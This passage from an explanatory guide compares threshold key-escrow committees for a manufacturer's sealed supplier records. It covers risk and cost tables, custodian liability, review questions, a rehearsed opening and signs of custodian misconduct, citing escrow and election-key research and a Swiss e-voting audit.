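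In a dispute over the manufacturer's record, the supplier always agrees to open it and the manufacturer always refuses. The supplier needs two more shares and can get them only from the three neutrals, so the neutrals decide by 2-of-3. The risk of wrongful opening is then 0.725%, six times the usual figure, and the risk of lost opening is 2.8%, about three times the usual figure. The same happens with the sales agent's record, with the roles reversed.

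The 0.725% is the risk if the supplier reads the record whenever it can. In a year when the supplier doesn't try, all three neutrals would have to misbehave, because the manufacturer won't help anyone steal its own secrets. Averaged over the years, the risk is higher than with five neutrals if the supplier tries more often than about one year in seven. The 2.8% doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty, since the manufacturer has a reason to refuse in every dispute it expects to lose.

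The way the firms appoint the neutrals can make both risks much worse. *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies*, by Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues, describes a panel of mediators for disputed Bitcoin payments, where the buyer and the seller can each pick the same number of mediators and choose one more together as a tie-breaker. If the firms pick three neutrals this way and each firm's own appointee sides with it, the tie-breaker decides alone, and the risks rise to 5% and 10%, the same as with a single custodian. A 4-of-7 committee with three appointees from each firm has the same weakness. Choosing every neutral together is safer, for example by having the firms take turns striking names from a long list.

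Goldfeder and colleagues also propose a different access rule, under which both parties can act together, or either party can act with a majority of the mediators. The firms can build this with ordinary 4-of-7 software by giving themselves two shares each and the three neutrals one each. When the firms agree, they can open a record without the neutrals. The neutrals have only three shares in total, so they can't sell a record to an outsider without a firm's help.

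This rule still lets the supplier open the record with the help of two dishonest neutrals. No design can prevent that, because neutrals who can rule for the supplier over the manufacturer's objection can also do so dishonestly. The rule also lets the two firms work together to block every opening, which would benefit them if their agents had colluded to fix prices.

### Comparing the committees

The last two columns show the total of the custodians' pay and the expected losses. The second-to-last column assumes that all custodians fail independently, and the last includes the 1% chance of an undiscovered common cause. The first row assumes that the supplier always tries to read the records.

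| Committee | Wrongful opening | Lost opening | Yearly pay | Yearly total if independent | Yearly total with a hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms and three neutrals, 3-of-5 | 0.725% | 2.8% | €12,000 | €28,740 | €48,595 |
| Five neutrals, 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.86% | €20,000 | €23,001 | €42,978 |
| Six neutrals, 4-of-6 | 0.0086% | 1.6% | €24,000 | €25,441 | €28,292 |
| Seven neutrals, 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.27% | €28,000 | €28,605 | €32,311 |

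The 4-of-7 committee has the lowest expected losses if everyone is independent, but it would cost €168,000 to run for six years. It costs €8,000 a year more than five neutrals and prevents only about €2,400 of losses.

Five neutral custodians are the cheapest choice if the firms have found every common cause. If they have missed one that exposes three shares, the whole archive can be opened. Adding a sixth custodian and setting the threshold at four costs about €2,400 a year more overall if there is no such cause, and saves about €14,700 if there is. The sixth custodian is worth adding if the chance of such a cause is above 0.14% a year, or about once in 700 years.

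Few committees could be that confident. Under Swiss rules, nobody may have access to more than one of the four machines that hold Swiss Post's election keys. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025) reports that auditors who visited a data centre in September 2025 found that all six members of the team there could access all four machines. The log of the latest physical work listed only one person, although the rules require two. The same audit company had already assessed this infrastructure four times. Swiss Post soon gave each machine its own locked rack and put the keys in separate safes. One case doesn't show how common such problems are, but this one arose despite strict rules and regular audits.

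The firms therefore choose six neutrals and require four to agree. Requiring four of five would cost about the same, but any two could then block an opening, and with five custodians in three states, at least two would be in the same state. Three custodians can block a 4-of-6 committee, so no state may have more than two. The trust company gives up its place and becomes the standby. It can replace either of the other EU custodians, but not one from the UK or Switzerland.

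### Liability, keys and the deadline

Four colluders who sold the whole archive would get €500,000 each. To reduce that payoff, each custodian keeps its shares in a device that can take part in at most two openings a month, which is enough for the expected two disputes and four drills a year. The colluders could then sell at most 24 records a year for a total of €240,000, or €60,000 per colluder.

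Suppose an auditor compares the devices' logs with the list of requests every year, and has an 80% chance of noticing an opening that nobody requested. Each custodian must then stand to lose €75,000 (€60,000 ÷ 0.8). If the auditor has the same chance of catching them every year, this also deters colluders who plan to keep selling until they are caught. It doesn't deter colluders who have found a way to falsify the logs, because the auditor will probably miss their later sales too.

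The 80% is a guess, and if the true figure were 25%, the penalty would have to be €240,000. Lin and colleagues recommend using a high estimate of what colluders could earn and a low estimate of what they would lose. A safe upper limit on the price is what the information is worth to the buyer.

A cash deposit of €75,000 would cost each custodian €3,750 a year at 5% interest, almost as much as its pay. The contract can instead make each custodian liable for that sum and require proof that it could pay. If the non-profit can afford only €15,000, the other five should each accept liability for €95,000, so that any four custodians together have at least €300,000 at stake.

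The committee makes a new key every year. Each key protects about 33 records, and the committee erases the old shares once the last possible claim has lapsed. The liability doesn't change, because the same custodians hold the new shares.

Custodians have five working days to answer. If too few respond, the applicant asks again the following week. If the absences are temporary and unrelated, the second request cuts the risk of failing to open the records from 1.6% to about 0.03%. The arbitration institution on the committee should not also run the tribunal that orders openings, because it would then be checking its own orders.

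### Which assumptions matter most

Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others alone, including the 1% chance of a hidden cause.

| Assumption | Value used | The choice changes if it is | Better committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a hidden cause exposes three shares | 1% | Below 0.14% | Five neutrals, 3-of-5 |
| Yearly chance that one cause destroys three shares | 0% | Above about 1.7% | Seven neutrals, 4-of-7 |
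| Chance that a custodian is absent | 10% | Above about 20% | Seven neutrals, 4-of-7 |
| Loss from a wrongful opening of the archive | €2 million | Below about €700,000 | Both firms and three neutrals, 3-of-5 |
| Yearly cost of one custodian | €4,000 | Above about €10,800 | Both firms and three neutrals, 3-of-5 |
| Yearly chance that a custodian misbehaves | 5% | No value from 0% to 20% changes it | |

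The row on destroyed shares assumes that the archive holds evidence for six future disputes, worth €240,000. If all six custodians use the same model of device, the risk of loss could easily exceed 1.7%, so the firms should either require different models or pay for the seventh custodian.

The chance that a single custodian misbehaves is the hardest input to estimate, but it doesn't affect this choice. The chance of a hidden common cause matters far more, so the firms should spend their effort looking for one.

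The choice also depends on how much the manufacturer distrusts its suppliers. Under Goldfeder and colleagues' rule, a committee of both firms and three neutrals would be cheaper than one of six neutrals if the supplier tried to read the records in fewer than about 40% of years. Two firms that have traded with each other for decades might reasonably prefer the committee that includes them both. It suits this manufacturer less because every supplier would need its own shares, under a separate key, before its first order.

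### Reviewing an existing committee: documents

A supplier will often have to decide whether to trust a committee that the manufacturer set up years ago. The manufacturer should also review its own committee from time to time, because custodians change owners, staff and software. The reviewer should start by asking for these documents:

- the contract, with every amendment and the current access rule
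- the minutes of the key generation, including who was there, which program they ran and what public key they produced
- every request so far, with each custodian's answer and its reasons
- the logs of the devices and of the rooms where custodians keep them
- evidence of what happened to the shares of former custodians
- the latest inventory of common causes, with proof of ownership and funding

Documents show what custodians are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. The problem at Swiss Post, for example, came to light when the auditors visited the machines. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2026) reviewed four cantons, including Basel-Stadt, on 27 requirements that a voting software update might have affected. It relied on the cantons' documents and assumed that their security measures worked, without watching anyone carry them out. It found "a high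 level of compliance". Two months later, Basel-Stadt could not open its electronic ballot box. The review was too narrow to count as a test of the USB sticks, but it shows that a good report may be weak evidence that a committee can open anything.

### Questions for each custodian

The reviewer should visit each custodian and speak to the people who would handle a request, without the manufacturer or the committee's secretary present.

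- Who can use your share, and who could do so if you were away?
- Where did your program come from, and how do you know that nobody has changed it?
- What would make you refuse a request, and when did you last refuse one?
- Where is your backup, and when did you last restore it?
- Has anyone asked you for a copy of your share?
- What is the fingerprint of the committee's public key?

The last question guards against a simple way to bypass the committee. Benaloh and colleagues point out that election trustees must check that the election uses the key they generated, because somebody else could substitute their own. The manufacturer's software could likewise seal records to a key that only the manufacturer controls, and the custodians would not notice until the first opening failed. The reviewer should compare the fingerprint each custodian gives with the fingerprint of the key in the sealing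 software.

### A rehearsed opening

The rehearsal should use a real record, which both firms agree to open because its contents no longer matter. A file that the reviewer seals specially would test the custodians but not the manufacturer's software. For the 4-of-6 committee, a rehearsal could go as follows:

1. Choose one of the oldest records that could still matter in a dispute, to test old shares and old storage.
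2. Send the request through the normal channel and note when each custodian answers.
3. Collect partial decryptions from all six custodians, even after the first four have arrived.
4. Open the record once with the answers of custodians 1 to 4 and again with those of custodians 3 to 6. Together, the two attempts test every share.
5. Compare the opened record with a copy or hash from another source.
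6. Check that each device has logged exactly one new decryption.

If custodian 5's share is faulty, the first attempt will succeed and the second will fail. A committee that stopped at four answers would miss the fault. Even a perfect rehearsal can't rule out that the software also encrypts each record to a second, secret key, something only a review of the program can detect.

### Signs of trouble

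None of these signs proves misconduct, but each deserves an explanation.

| Sign | What may be behind it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Every device runs one vendor's program and updates itself | The vendor could copy or disable every share | Stop automatic updates and have someone independent check each one |
| Several answers arrive within seconds from the same network | One machine may hold several shares | Inspect the custodians' devices |
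| Custodians answer written questions in the same words | Someone may have told them what to say | Ask again in person |
| A custodian has never refused a request | It may approve everything without reading it | Send it requests with deliberate mistakes |
| The organiser promises that it can always recover a record | It may keep spare shares or the whole key | Ask how, and have it demonstrate |
| A device has logged more decryptions than there were requests | Somebody may have opened a record wrongly | Preserve the logs and investigate |

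A custodian that has never refused a request may have received only sound ones. Two flawed requests are usually enough to tell whether it is careful. If a careful custodian misses 5% of flawed requests, it will approve two in a row only once in 400 times.

If the reviewer finds that somebody has copied up to three shares, the custodians can replace all their shares and erase the old ones, which makes the copies useless. This doesn't help if somebody has four shares or the whole key. The committee then needs a new key for future records, and whoever has the old key can still read any older records they have copied. The parties should restrict access to the stored files at once and warn the firms whose secrets are in them.
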